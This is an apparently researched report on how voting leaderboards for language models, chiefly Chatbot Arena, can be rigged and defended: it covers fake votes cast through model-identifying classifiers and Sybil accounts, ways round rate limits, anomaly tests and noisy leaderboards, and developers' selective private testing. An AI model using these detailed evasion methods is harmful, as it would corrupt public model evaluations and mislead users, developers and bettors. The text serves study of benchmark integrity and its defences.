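If a model wins half of its n votes, w = n/2, so its log-odds rise by about 2k/n. One unit of log-odds equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 points on Arena's scale. For the Gemini model, the rise is 2 × 696/20,071, or about 0.069, which is roughly 12 points. The true effect is probably a little smaller, because a model in second place wins more than half its votes. At a 60% win rate, it would be about 10 points.

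The formula also shows why low-ranked models move more easily. Their w is small because they usually have fewer votes on record and have won a smaller share of them. If LLaMA-13B won a quarter of its 2,443 votes, 126 false wins would raise it by about 33 points, compared with about 2 for the Gemini model.

For false losses, the number of past losses l replaces w. Strong models have few losses, so a false loss lowers a strong model's rating by more than a false win raises it. An attacker who wants first place may therefore do better by voting against the leader than by voting only for their own model.

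### Voting in battles between other models

An attacker who votes only when the target appears ignores the other 98% of battles. Min and colleagues pointed out that those battles also affect the target's rank, because the Bradley–Terry model fits all the ratings together.

Suppose three models, T, X and Y, have equal ratings because each pair has split 100 votes evenly. Someone then adds 20 false votes for Y over X. Y's rating rises by about 20 points and X's falls by about 20. T's rating stays the same because the changes in its two opponents' ratings cancel out. T is now about 20 points ahead of X, even though it appeared in no new battles.

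With real data the changes do not cancel exactly. If T has met X more often than it has met Y, the fall in X's rating makes T's past wins over X count for less, and T's rating falls slightly. X's rating falls further, so T's rating still rises relative to X's.

Min and colleagues compared this all-battle rigging with target-only rigging on about 1.7 million past votes for 129 models. They first assumed that the attacker knows the name of every model. They chose six target models, which started in 92nd place on average. After 20,000 new votes, target-only rigging raised the targets by about 4 places and all-battle rigging raised them by about 10. After 50,000 new votes, target-only rigging raised them by about 13 places and all-battle rigging by about 21 or 22.

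Rigging moved better-known models less. Across the 22 models that Huang, Nasr and colleagues had used, all-battle rigging raised a model by about 2 places on average, and target-only rigging by about 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from fifth to fourth, and GPT-4o mini stayed in fourth.

These figures are hard to compare with those of Huang, Nasr and colleagues, because Min and colleagues count every battle as a vote, even when a target-only attacker abstains. Only about 310 of their 20,000 battles would include the target, so target-only rigging gains its 4 places with about 310 votes for the target. All-battle rigging gains 10 places but may manipulate nearly all 20,000 votes, so it gains more places per battle but far fewer per false vote.

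The paper's abstract says that all-battle rigging can improve rankings with "only hundreds of new votes". The smallest number of votes in its tables is 5,000, which raised target models in the lower part of the ranking by 5 places on average. That is one place per 1,000 votes, so a few hundred could be enough to pass a model that is very close, but the 5,000-vote result is firmer.

The attack also works under less favourable conditions. When the attacker could not identify the models in half the battles, the gain fell from about 10 places to between 4 and 6. When the target never appeared, the gain was still 5 or 6 places. Adding 100,000 honest votes from other users reduced the gain by at most 2 places. These votes only confirm the ratings the models already had, while the false votes all shift the ratings in one direction.

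Min and colleagues combined several of these difficulties in a case study, using 25 models, about 23,000 votes on English questions and their own imperfect classifier. They tried to raise four models. Target-only rigging that always recognised the target gained between 1 and 3 places. The stronger version of all-battle rigging gained about 5, but it requires the full record of past votes. A version that uses only the published ratings, as an outsider would probably have to, gained about 3, which is a much smaller improvement on target-only rigging than in the idealised test.

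Cho and Kim tried an attack between the two extremes, in which the attacker votes for the target and against the three models that led the ranking at the start. They used about 140,000 battles that Arena released in July 2025. Moving OpenAI's o3 from fifth place to first took 22,200 interactions, compared with 45,800 for target-only rigging, though it required 3,066 votes instead of 1,618. Raising o3 to second place took 2,000 interactions instead of 16,800. Their stronger classifier helped little with o3, which reached first place in 26,400 interactions with a simple character count. It helped more with Llama 4 Scout, which started in 45th place, reducing the interactions from 109,100 to 64,700. Cho and Kim warn that these numbers show relative risk, not the exact effort needed to attack the real site.

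### Honest votes on chosen questions

An attacker can also raise a target model's rank without recognising any model, by voting honestly but asking questions that suit the target. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated this using about 100,000 votes on 55 models. It added up to 10,000 battles in the language where each target did best, copying real battles and their results. Extra battles in Hungarian moved Reka Core from 33rd to 18th place. The method also works without rare languages, since choosing questions by traits such as creativity or mathematics raised models by up to 14 places.

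Every vote in this attack is a true preference, so a check for false votes would not detect it. The distortion comes from treating one kind of question as representative of all use. Genuine fans could cause the same distortion without coordinating, for example if a model became popular in one country.

Fleisig and colleagues also tested duplicate entries. If a target model does unusually well against model C, adding copies of C gives the target more favourable battles and improves its rating relative to its competitors. Adding ten copies of the model that helped the target most moved one target from 19th to 4th place, but the average gain was under 3 places. When they combined extra entries with chosen questions, the largest rise was 45 places. Adding ten copies on Arena would require the site to list ten near-identical models and collect a full set of votes on each, which someone would probably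 notice.

For comparison, they also simulated ordinary all-battle rigging with up to 10,000 false votes, about 10% of the total. Models rose by up to 20 places, and many rose 2 or 3 places with fewer than 2,000 false votes. The easiest models to raise were just below a cluster of models with slightly higher ratings.

### Careless votes and near-ties

Some bad votes come from people who click without reading. Zhao and colleagues took about 55,000 released votes and replaced 10% of them with random choices. Of the three models they followed, one rose from 39th to 34th place, one fell from 36th to 41st, and one stayed 21st. Nobody was trying to help or harm these models, so the changes show how weakly the data determine ranks in the middle of the leaderboard. Zhao and colleagues point out that no study has measured what share of Arena's visitors vote carelessly, so 10% is an assumption.

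They then simulated an attacker who controls 10% of the votes and casts them for the target model whenever it appears. The same three models rose from 39th to 28th, from 36th to 29th and from 21st to 17th. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the records, so the attacker had to alter at most a few hundred votes for each.

A ranking can depend on even fewer votes if two models are nearly tied. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the ratings to check the result. This method can miss fragile rankings, but refitting confirms any that it finds.

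In a set of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another at the top. In both votes, the second-placed version had surprisingly lost, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five. Arena's separate rankings for other tasks were less fragile. Changing the leader required removing 28 of 29,845 votes for vision, 18 of 10,501 for web development and 61 of 24,469 for search. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, it required removing 92 of 3,355.

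These numbers don't measure how hard an attack would be, because an attacker on Arena can add votes but cannot delete other people's, and Huang, Shen and colleagues chose the two votes after seeing all the results. Their result mainly shows how close the two models were. By the formula above, removing two losses from a model with 1,000 losses raises its rating by about a third of a point. A ranking that treated the two versions of GPT-4 as tied would have lost almost no information. But if a site or company names a single winner, the last few votes can decide which model wins, and an attacker could cast them.

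### From offline copies to the live site

The offline studies assume that the site accepts the false votes. The only evidence on this comes from a small test that Zhao and colleagues ran on the live site on 13 October 2024. Their program submitted 100 questions, read the answers and voted, getting past bot checks from Cloudflare and Google. They had it vote only for ties to avoid favouring any model.

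This shows that the checks in place that day could miss a small automated campaign, but not that they would have missed 45,000 questions, 450 times as many, or that today's checks have the same weakness. The site also limited daily votes from each internet address and looked for voters whose choices differed from the usual pattern. Two of the three groups tested such defences offline, with mixed results.

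None of the attack simulations specifies which accounts cast the false votes, although this determines how large a Sybil attack would have to be. The average user in the records that Huang, Nasr and colleagues used had cast 3.5 votes. At that rate, an attacker would need about 200 accounts to cast 696 votes, or about 800 accounts if mistaken votes are included. If each account could safely cast 50 votes, about 60 accounts would be enough, even with the mistakes. The number of accounts needed therefore depends less on the mathematics of the ranking than on how many votes each account can cast before it attracts attention.

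A simulation also cannot show whether anyone has carried out such an attack. The January 2025 paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues includes a note from Chatbot Arena that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. This is weak evidence that none had happened, because an attacker who voted like ordinary users in most battles would be hard to detect. The past votes, which all the simulations treat as honest, could therefore already include false ones.

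### What more votes change

Arena's 82 million votes are spread over several leaderboards. The text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes and about 300 models, according to Fleisig and colleagues. Each vote involves two models, so the average is about 33,000 votes per model, up from about 26,000 in the 2024 data. The number of text votes has tripled, but the number of models has more than doubled, so each model has only slightly more protection against vote rigging than before.

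The formula gives the number of false wins that would raise a model by 12 points, assuming it wins half its votes. The last column gives the rating's margin of error under honest voting, at 95% confidence.

| Votes on record | False wins for a 12-point rise | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36 | ±22 points |
| 20,000 | 715 | ±5 points |
| 33,000 | 1,180 | ±4 points |
| 100,000 | 3,580 | ±2 points |

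If the 300 models on today's text leaderboard have equal odds of appearing, each is in one battle in 150, so 1,180 false wins for an average model would require nearly 180,000 interactions. That is about four times the 45,000 in the 2024 simulation. Growth makes an attack more laborious, but no more than proportionally. When Fleisig and colleagues varied their dataset from a quarter to twice its original size, the number of false votes required grew roughly in line with it. Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, have about as many votes as the original dataset.

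New models have much less protection, because Arena can list a model after 1,000 votes. At that point, 36 false wins would add 12 points to its score, which is well within the margin of error and so would not look suspicious. A new model may also appear far more often than usual. In the 100 battles that Zhao and colleagues ran on the live site, a fifth of the answers came from two versions of Yi-Lightning, which its developer released two days later, so each version appeared on average in up to one battle in five. At that rate, an attacker would need about 180 interactions to cast 36 votes.

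The advantage shrinks as honest votes arrive, and once the model has 20,000 votes, those 36 false wins add less than one point. But companies often advertise a model's rank soon after its release. Zhao and colleagues mention that Google's chief scientist cited a high place on Chatbot Arena as evidence of a new model's success.

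## Tests of defences for voting leaderboards

A rich enough attacker can hire real people to vote, and Huang, Nasr and colleagues concede that no leaderboard can fully prevent this. They therefore judge a defence by how much it adds to the attack cost, which they write as

attack cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × (price per account) + N × (price per action) + (cost of the classifier)

N is the number of actions (questions or votes), and m is the most actions one account can perform. The brackets round N/m up to a whole number of accounts. The classifier recognises the target model's answers and has a one-time cost of at most $440.

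### The price of 45,000 questions

A simulated attacker needed 45,000 questions to move a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro from second place to first. On a site with no defences, one account can ask them all at almost no cost. The table shows the effect of adding defences, assuming for illustration that each account costs 50 cents.

| Defence | Accounts | Cost of accounts | Cost of actions | Classifier | Total |
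|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $0.50 | about $0 | $440 | about $440 |
| 100 questions per account | 450 | $225 | about $0 | $440 | $665 |
| 10 questions per account | 4,500 | $2,250 | about $0 | $440 | $2,690 |
| 100 questions per account, every question new | 450 | $225 | $99,000 | in cost of actions | $99,225 |

At this price, accounts cost more than the classifier only if the limit is about 50 questions or fewer. The rule in the last row, under which the site ignores or down-weights votes on previously used questions, raises the total far more. An attacker who trains a separate classifier for each question then has to collect 50 new training answers from each of about 30 models, at roughly $2.20 per question.

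The $99,000 estimate is probably much too high. The rule applies when the site computes the ratings, so it affects only questions that end in a vote. An attacker could repeat one question until the target appears, vote, and then switch to a new one. The 696 votes for the target would cost about $1,500 in new questions, or $6,400 including votes wasted on false alarms. To impose the full cost, the site would have to block repeated questions even when nobody votes on them.

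Second, an attacker can train one classifier that works on any question, as Min and colleagues did. The 100,000 answers they trained it on would cost about $256 at the highest price Huang, Nasr and colleagues assumed. A developer may not need a classifier, because it can put a hidden statistical pattern, called a watermark, into its own model's text.

### Logins, rate limits and CAPTCHAs

A compulsory login makes it harder to vote under many identities, because an attacker has to obtain hundreds of email addresses, phone numbers or social media profiles, while most honest visitors already have one. But people may ask different questions once they are no longer anonymous, which would change what the leaderboard measures.

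Rate limits reduce m. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest basing the limit on honest users' behaviour, for example by setting it at the median number of questions. But a limit at the median would stop up to half of honest users from asking as many questions as they want. Limits that reset also give less protection than the formula implies. If each account can ask 100 questions a day, 45 accounts can ask 45,000 questions in ten days. At 50 cents per account, that costs $22.50 instead of the $225 given by the formula. The delay still helps protect a new model's first ranking, when a few dozen false votes can matter.

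A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, but an attacker can pay a service to solve it, so it adds to the price of each action. If each solution cost a fifth of a cent, 45,000 would cost $90. Huang, Nasr and colleagues assessed logins, rate limits and CAPTCHAs only through the formula. Their experiments dealt with detecting suspicious voters.

### Finding users who vote unlike everyone else

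The paper *Chatbot Arena* describes a test for anomalous users that compares each of a user's votes with earlier votes on the same two models. SciArena, a platform similar to Arena but for questions about scientific literature, later adopted the test, and *SciArena* (2025) gives the formula.

Suppose 99 earlier voters compared models A and B, and 9 of them preferred B. A new vote for B gets the value p = (9 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.1, and a vote for A gets p = 1. The software combines the values of all the user's votes so far:

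M = −2 × Σ ln p

Each vote for B adds 4.6 to M, and each vote for A adds nothing. The software flags the user if M exceeds a threshold, taken from the chi-squared distribution, that honest voters would rarely reach. It checks at five random points in the user's history and raises the threshold to account for the repetition. With the error rate α set at 0.1, the threshold after ten votes is about 35. In ten battles like the one above, a user would have to choose the unpopular model at least eight times to exceed it.

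The developers tried the test on 25 hand-picked anomalous users and 25 normal ones. The anomalous users had, for example, typed "hi" a hundred times or entered garbled text. With α at 0.1, the test flagged 13 of the anomalous users and one normal user. That is a true positive rate of 52%. The developers reported it as 90%, but the figure of 13 out of 14 is the share of flagged users who were anomalous. The test missed people who behaved oddly only some of the time, as a careful attacker would.

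### Spreading votes over many accounts

The test can flag an account only after several surprising votes. After three votes, the threshold is about 15.0, but three votes for the unpopular model in the example add up to only 13.8, so the test cannot flag an account that stops there. Such an account would not look unusual, since the average user in the Arena data had cast 3.5 votes. An attacker could cast the 696 false votes for Gemini from 232 accounts with three votes each, which would cost $116 at 50 cents per account.

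A group of 232 accounts that favour the same model would be conspicuous, but a test that examines each account separately cannot detect the pattern. A site has to look for connections between accounts, as TTS Arena, a similar leaderboard for text-to-speech models, does. According to TTS Arena's *Voting*, its software searches for groups of accounts that share an internet address or device fingerprint and favour one model. It then removes their past votes and recomputes the ratings.

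TTS Arena also requires a login with an account at least 30 days old, so an attacker has to buy accounts or prepare them a month ahead. Its software records high-risk votes but leaves them out of the ratings without telling the voter, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn what works. Only votes on unused sentences from the site's own pool count, so attackers cannot choose text that suits their model or classifier. As a result, the ranking no longer reflects text that visitors bring. TTS Arena gives no detection rates for these measures, and the search for groups would be less effective against an attacker who gives every account its own address and device.

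### Attackers who imitate honest voters

Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested another way to detect individual attackers. Their method uses past votes to estimate the probability that an honest user would cast each of an account's votes, then multiplies these probabilities. It flags the account if fewer than 1% of simulated honest users have a voting record at least as improbable. By design, this would also flag about 1% of honest users, or nearly 5,000 of the 477,322 people in the data. The real number could be higher, because some honest users have unusual preferences.

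The method detected attackers who voted for their target and chose at random in all other battles. It failed when attackers used the public leaderboard to choose the higher-ranked model in the rest. The target rarely appears, so nearly all of these attackers' votes agree with the majority. Their accounts can look more normal than those of honest users, who sometimes prefer the lower-ranked model.

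Huang, Nasr and colleagues proposed a noisy leaderboard to catch these imitators. The site adds small random errors to the ratings it publishes and keeps the accurate ratings private. Attackers who copy the published order also copy its errors, while honest visitors judge the answers themselves. The site calculates whether each account's votes better fit the published or the accurate ratings.

Suppose two models are equally good, but the published ratings put one of them 50 points ahead. Honest visitors choose that model 50% of the time, while an imitator who votes at the rate the published ratings predict chooses it 57% of the time. On average, it takes about 450 votes on such pairs before the imitator's record is 100 times more likely under the published ratings than under accurate ones. An imitator who always chooses the model with the higher published rating reaches that point after 35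 votes. Very few accounts cast 450 votes, so a test that relies on small errors in the published ratings will mostly catch crude imitators.

Larger errors made detection more reliable in the experiments but also moved models further from their correct ranks. This is worst where models are nearly tied. Errors of 10 or 20 points would have scrambled third to seventh place on Arena's December 2023 list. Attackers could also avoid the trap by using a language model, instead of the leaderboard, to choose their votes in battles that don't include their target. The errors would also have to stay secret, but Arena's current policy promises that anyone can audit the leaderboard using published data.

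### Blocking users and filtering votes

Min and colleagues tested a simpler rule against an attacker who abstains whenever the target is absent. The rule suspends a user who makes the same choice many times in a row, counting abstention as a choice, and discards the user's next 200 votes. Even when the rule allowed 100 identical choices in a row, it removed about 80% of the attacker's gain in rank. With 129 models, the chance that the target is absent from 100 consecutive battles is about one in five, so this attacker soon triggers the rule.

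But the rule is easy to avoid. An attacker who switches accounts before the hundredth battle never triggers it, and needs just over 200 accounts for the 20,000 battles in the main simulations. An attacker can also avoid it by voting like an ordinary user in the other battles. In Min and colleagues' simulations without defences, this raised the target by about as many places as abstaining did.

They also tested the method of Huang, Nasr and colleagues against all-battle rigging, where the attacker casts false votes even when the target is absent. The method initially detected the version that uses the full record of past votes, but when the attacker cast about 20% of the votes normally, detection fell to 20% and the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain in rank. The version that uses only published ratings, which an outsider would be more likely to use, was hard to detect even without normal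 votes.

An attacker with many accounts can evade tests of individual users, so Min and colleagues also tried filtering individual votes. Their filter discards a vote if the losing model's chance of winning, based on the existing ratings, was above a set limit. All-battle rigging raised the target by about 10 places without the filter, 9 or 10 with the limit at 90%, and 6 or 7 with the limit at 70%.

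Much of the gain remains partly because the filter never discards a vote between two models less than 147 points apart, the lead that corresponds to a 70% chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry formula. Most neighbours on the leaderboard are much closer than that, so false votes between them pass through.

The filter also harms honest voting. If a weaker model wins a quarter of its battles against a stronger one, the filter discards all those wins and keeps the losses. The weaker model's rating then falls further, which makes its next win look even less likely. A good new model with a few unlucky early results could have trouble recovering.

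### Giving unreliable voters less weight

A rating method can also reduce the influence of unreliable voters without removing them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, add a reliability number θk for each voter k to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(voter k prefers i to j) = 1/(1 + e^(−θk(Ri − Rj)))

A voter with a high θ nearly always prefers the higher-rated model. A voter with θ = 0 chooses at random, and one with a negative θ tends to prefer the lower-rated model. The software estimates the ratings and the θ values together, and each vote affects the ratings in proportion to the voter's θ.

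Reversing all the ratings and the signs of all the θ values fits the votes equally well, so the votes alone do not determine which end of the ranking is the top. When Liu and colleagues ran the calculation five times without a further condition, two runs gave one order and three gave the reverse. They solved this by requiring the θ values to add up to 1, which in effect assumes that most voters are honest, and a Sybil attack can make that assumption false.

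The test used 4,321 votes on 20 models, cast by 42 Arena users in 2023. The votes of up to half of these users were then corrupted by reversing them, changing them at random or turning them into ties. Ties hardly affected any of the rankings. With the other two kinds of corruption, the new method's rankings differed from the original about 30% as much as those from ordinary ratings did. The method also scored about 90% at identifying the corrupted users, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms.

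These corrupted users voted badly in every battle, whereas a careful vote rigger would follow the public ranking except when the target appears. Such an attacker would earn a high θ, and the method would then give their false votes more weight than an average visitor's. Liu and colleagues suggest that sites could reward voters who have a high θ, but this would also encourage honest users to guess the majority's choice instead of giving their own.

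The method also needs many votes from each person. Liu and colleagues excluded everyone with fewer than 50, which left 42 users out of about 13,000 internet addresses, and roughly 13% of the votes. This minimum removes accounts that cast only a few votes, but it leaves so few voters that a Sybil attacker with 43 accounts and 50 votes on each would outnumber them and could take over the ranking.

### Arena's current rules

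Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) allows each user only one account. It prohibits automated access, payment for votes, and votes that are false, misleading, excessive or in bad faith. The terms do not define "excessive", and Arena invites visitors in its FAQ to vote as often as they like. The one-account rule gives the company grounds to act against second accounts but does not help it detect them.

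New users can sign up with Google or an email address, though not a temporary one, according to Arena's *How to Create an Account in Arena* (2026). The page's examples of features that require a login include image and video comparisons and chats with a named model, but not Battle Mode for text. If visitors can vote in text battles without an account, the one-account rule does little to protect the text leaderboard, and the site has to rely on other signals such as internet addresses.

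Arena limits how often people can use each model and how often they can chat overall (*Arena Troubleshooting*, 2026), but it does not publish the limits. This secrecy makes it harder for attackers to stay just below them, but it also prevents outsiders from putting a real value for m into the attack-cost formula.

Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns in September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The stated purpose was to exclude arbitrary votes, meaning votes that do not depend on the quality of the answers. In January 2026, Arena began applying its filters more consistently and extended the removal of duplicate votes to image and video leaderboards. These changes barely affected the rankings. This may be because few votes were false, or because the filters mainly caught careless voters, whose errors tend to cancel out.

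In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of ordinary chats with a named model into battles between two random models. It has counted the resulting votes since May. These chats require a login, so the votes come from account holders, many of whom did not visit the site to vote. Arena introduced the change to collect more votes, not to improve security. Attackers can still use Battle Mode, but they must outweigh more honest votes.

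LMArena's older *Chatbot Arena Policy* named Sybil attacks as a concern and announced plans for statistical defences and optional logins, both of which Arena has since introduced. Its current policy has no section on voting security, but its rules on sampling and data still affect how hard an attack is. The April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, said that new and leading public models might appear more often than others. Appearing more often brings these models honest votes faster but also makes them easier for an attacker to reach.

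Under the older policy, Arena also promised to publish every vote behind the leaderboard from July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce the ratings. It now releases only a fraction of its data. This hinders the version of all-battle rigging that uses the full record, but it also gives outside researchers less evidence for finding false votes.

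## Recorded gaming of model leaderboards

There is no confirmed public case of anyone rigging Arena's ranking with fake voters. In January 2025, Arena knew of no attempts, according to its note in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, and no rigging incident appears in the changelog it has kept since July 2025.

In July 2025, Arena said that it limits how many votes it keeps on the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also drops votes from conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity, which are less than 4% of the total. These figures don't measure rigging, because many honest visitors type "hi" or ask a chatbot its name. A figure for the votes removed by Arena's filter against anomalous voters would be more informative, but Arena doesn't give one.

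An anonymous poster on an internet forum claimed to have manipulated LMArena's ranking to win bets on which company would lead it. Readers of the post estimated the profit at $10,000 to $15,000. LMArena replied that a Python script would not be enough to get past its defences. The post then disappeared, and one reader said LMArena had requested its removal. Others noted that LMArena never said it had found and blocked these particular votes. Outsiders can't tell whether the poster moved the ranking, won by luck, or made the story up.

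The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none occurred. Careful attackers are hard to detect, and only Arena has the complete voting records. It removes suspicious votes before it releases any data. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about 2 million battles for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical study of the site, but they did not investigate vote rigging and noted that investigating it is hard without the raw data. Arena's income also depends on trust in its ranking, so it has little commercial reason to publicise a successful attack.

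### Bets on the ranking, and paid feedback

People can bet on Arena's ranking through prediction markets, where traders buy shares that pay out if a stated event happens. One market paid out according to which company had the highest Arena score at noon Eastern Time on 31 August 2025. Struct's *Will Google have the top AI model on August 31* reports that it had 3,554 traders and a volume of $2 million. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, by the security company Castle, describes a similar market on the Polymarket exchange that will settle based on the text leaderboard at noon on 31 December 2026.

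These bets give people with no connection to an AI company a reason to rig votes. Suppose a share pays $1 if a company leads the ranking, and a trader buys 20,000 shares at 20 cents each. If rigging raises the company's chance from 20% to 70%, the expected payout rises from $4,000 to $14,000, so the attack is worth up to $10,000 to the trader. With a limit of ten questions per account, the simulated attack that put a Gemini model in first place would cost about $2,700. The bet could cover that cost if Arena's filters missed the votes, although buying so many shares would raise their price.

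The votes also only need to stay in the ranking until the market settles. Castle describes a case from June 2026, when a sudden rise in streams put Malcolm Todd's song "Earrings" at the top of Spotify's daily US chart. Traders on the Kalshi exchange had given the song about a 2.5% chance of reaching the top. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth place, but Kalshi had already settled the market. Nobody has shown that a trader paid for the streams, and Castle reports no comparable case on Arena.

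Paying voters also gives them a reason to open extra accounts. Yupp, an Arena competitor founded in 2024, rewarded users for their feedback on models. It had attracted more than 1.3 million users when it announced its closure on 31 March 2026, according to *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. Yupp said it had not found a strong enough market, although some AI companies had paid for its evaluations. The reported explanation did not mention fake accounts, so the closure does not show how common they were.

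### Many entries from one developer

Developers' use of many entries is much better documented. Singh and colleagues studied 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they collected about 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributes 27 private model variants to Meta and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on the image leaderboard, for a total of 43. The startup Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Some attributions may be wrong because models sometimes misreport who made them. The three months studied came just before Meta released its Llama 4 models, when it had unusual reason to test.

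Singh and colleagues suspect that private testing of several variants at once began earlier. A Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, a ChatGPT model replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model regained the lead the next day. They consider this unlikely unless Google was testing several variants at the same time. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* says the site had evaluated just over 400 public models by April 2025, so its 300 or more private tests were routine.

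Eight of the study's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which enters its models on Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that a Cohere model appeared less often than competitors' models. The conflict of interest is a reason to check their interpretation, but in its reply, Arena disputes the meaning of the private-variant counts more than the counts themselves.

### How much the best of 27 gains by luck

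Each measured rating is the true rating plus a random error with standard deviation σ, so the highest-scoring of several equally good variants usually scores above its true rating. The largest error averages about 0.56σ for two variants, 1.54σ for ten, 2.0σ for 27 and 2.25σ for 50.

For a model that wins about half of its n votes, the Bradley–Terry formula gives

σ ≈ 347/√n

rating points. The table shows the average gain from luck alone.

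| Equally good variants | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 20,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 4 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 5 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 6 points |

Going from 27 variants to 50 adds at most 3 points, while collecting four times as many votes on each variant halves the gain.

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B on the live Arena site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. This is correct, but a developer can exploit that noise by publishing the 1069 and discarding the 1052. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

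The two sides disagree most about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues report in their summary that testing ten variants adds about 100 points, but in their main text that 20 variants add about 50. Arena simulated 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes and found a gain of about 11 points, close to the 14 points in the table. For luck alone to add 50 points with 20 variants, σ would have to be about 27 points, which would mean fewer than 200 votes per variant. Arena collects at least 1,000, so most of a 50-point gain would have to come from real differences between the variants.

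Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes the same distinction and argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. In practice both effects occur together. If the variants' true ratings vary by about as much as the noise (11 points), the best of 27 will score about 31 points above the average variant, with half of that lead due to luck.

### When fresh votes remove the gain

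New votes on the chosen model do not share the lucky errors that got it chosen. A score based only on these votes has no selection bias, though it still has ordinary random error. If the site instead adds the new votes to the old ones, the bias shrinks gradually:

remaining bias ≈ original bias × (test votes)/(test votes + fresh votes)

With 27 equally good variants and 3,000 test votes each, the original bias is about 13 points. It is still about 8 points after 2,000 fresh votes and falls to 2 only after roughly 16,000.

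In its reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena would mark the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. The "preliminary" tag Arena introduced in September 2025 applies regardless of how many variants the developer tested, but Arena no longer states how many fresh votes it requires. Its policy suggests that votes from testing still count toward the score. If so, Arena could remove the tag while much of the bias remains. By then, the public will already have seen any score the developer advertised on release day.

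Half of the lead is real and remains after fresh votes, because Arena's voters do prefer the chosen variant. That variant may or may not be more useful elsewhere.

### Access to data

Private testing also gives developers data, because a model's owner can see the prompts that users send it. When Cohere increased its variants on the site from one to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google's 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, received 29.7%.

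Some of this difference comes from how often the site shows each model. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while Reka's peak was 3.3%. Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the official list of retired models had only 47. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly and now keeps a public list of them.

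Arena also objected that the study reported open models' share of the data as only 8.8%, when the share was 40.9% in Arena's own statistics. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, whose share is 8.9% in the published paper. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

To test whether Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model with different shares of it. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 questions from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, and the version with 70% won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

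Arena replied that the experiment involved no human voters, so it does not show a 112% gain on Arena. Singh and colleagues had pointed out that Arena-Hard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on Arena-style questions. The experiment therefore mainly shows that training on Arena data helps with such questions.

The last dispute concerns who could use private testing. Arena said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues say they did not learn that some companies were testing several variants until after they contacted the organisers in November 2024. According to The Decoder,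 the LMArena team acknowledged that the support developers receive may vary.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, a Meta model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental ranked second on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the released model. The released version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

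Arena published more than 2,000 battles involving Meta's model and added the released version to the site. It said in a statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to optimise for human preference. Arena added that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Arena was updating its rules.

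The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* says that one provider tested 27 private variants before one of its models appeared publicly in second place, which matches Maverick's position. But the main problem with Maverick was that people voted on an experimental version they could not download. More votes would have measured that version's popularity more precisely without correcting for the substitution.

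When Arena lists a model shortly before its official release, the developer must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two turn out to differ. The April 2026 policy also let a developer choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers. This could have made a model on Arena behave differently from the public version, and the later policy does not mention the option.

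Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every variant and to set a public limit on how many can be tested at once, such as three. Arena has adopted neither change, although these two would do the most to limit selection. Under its current policy, developers still receive results for unreleased models privately and can withdraw a model during testing, but they cannot stop a test of a public model once it has begun.

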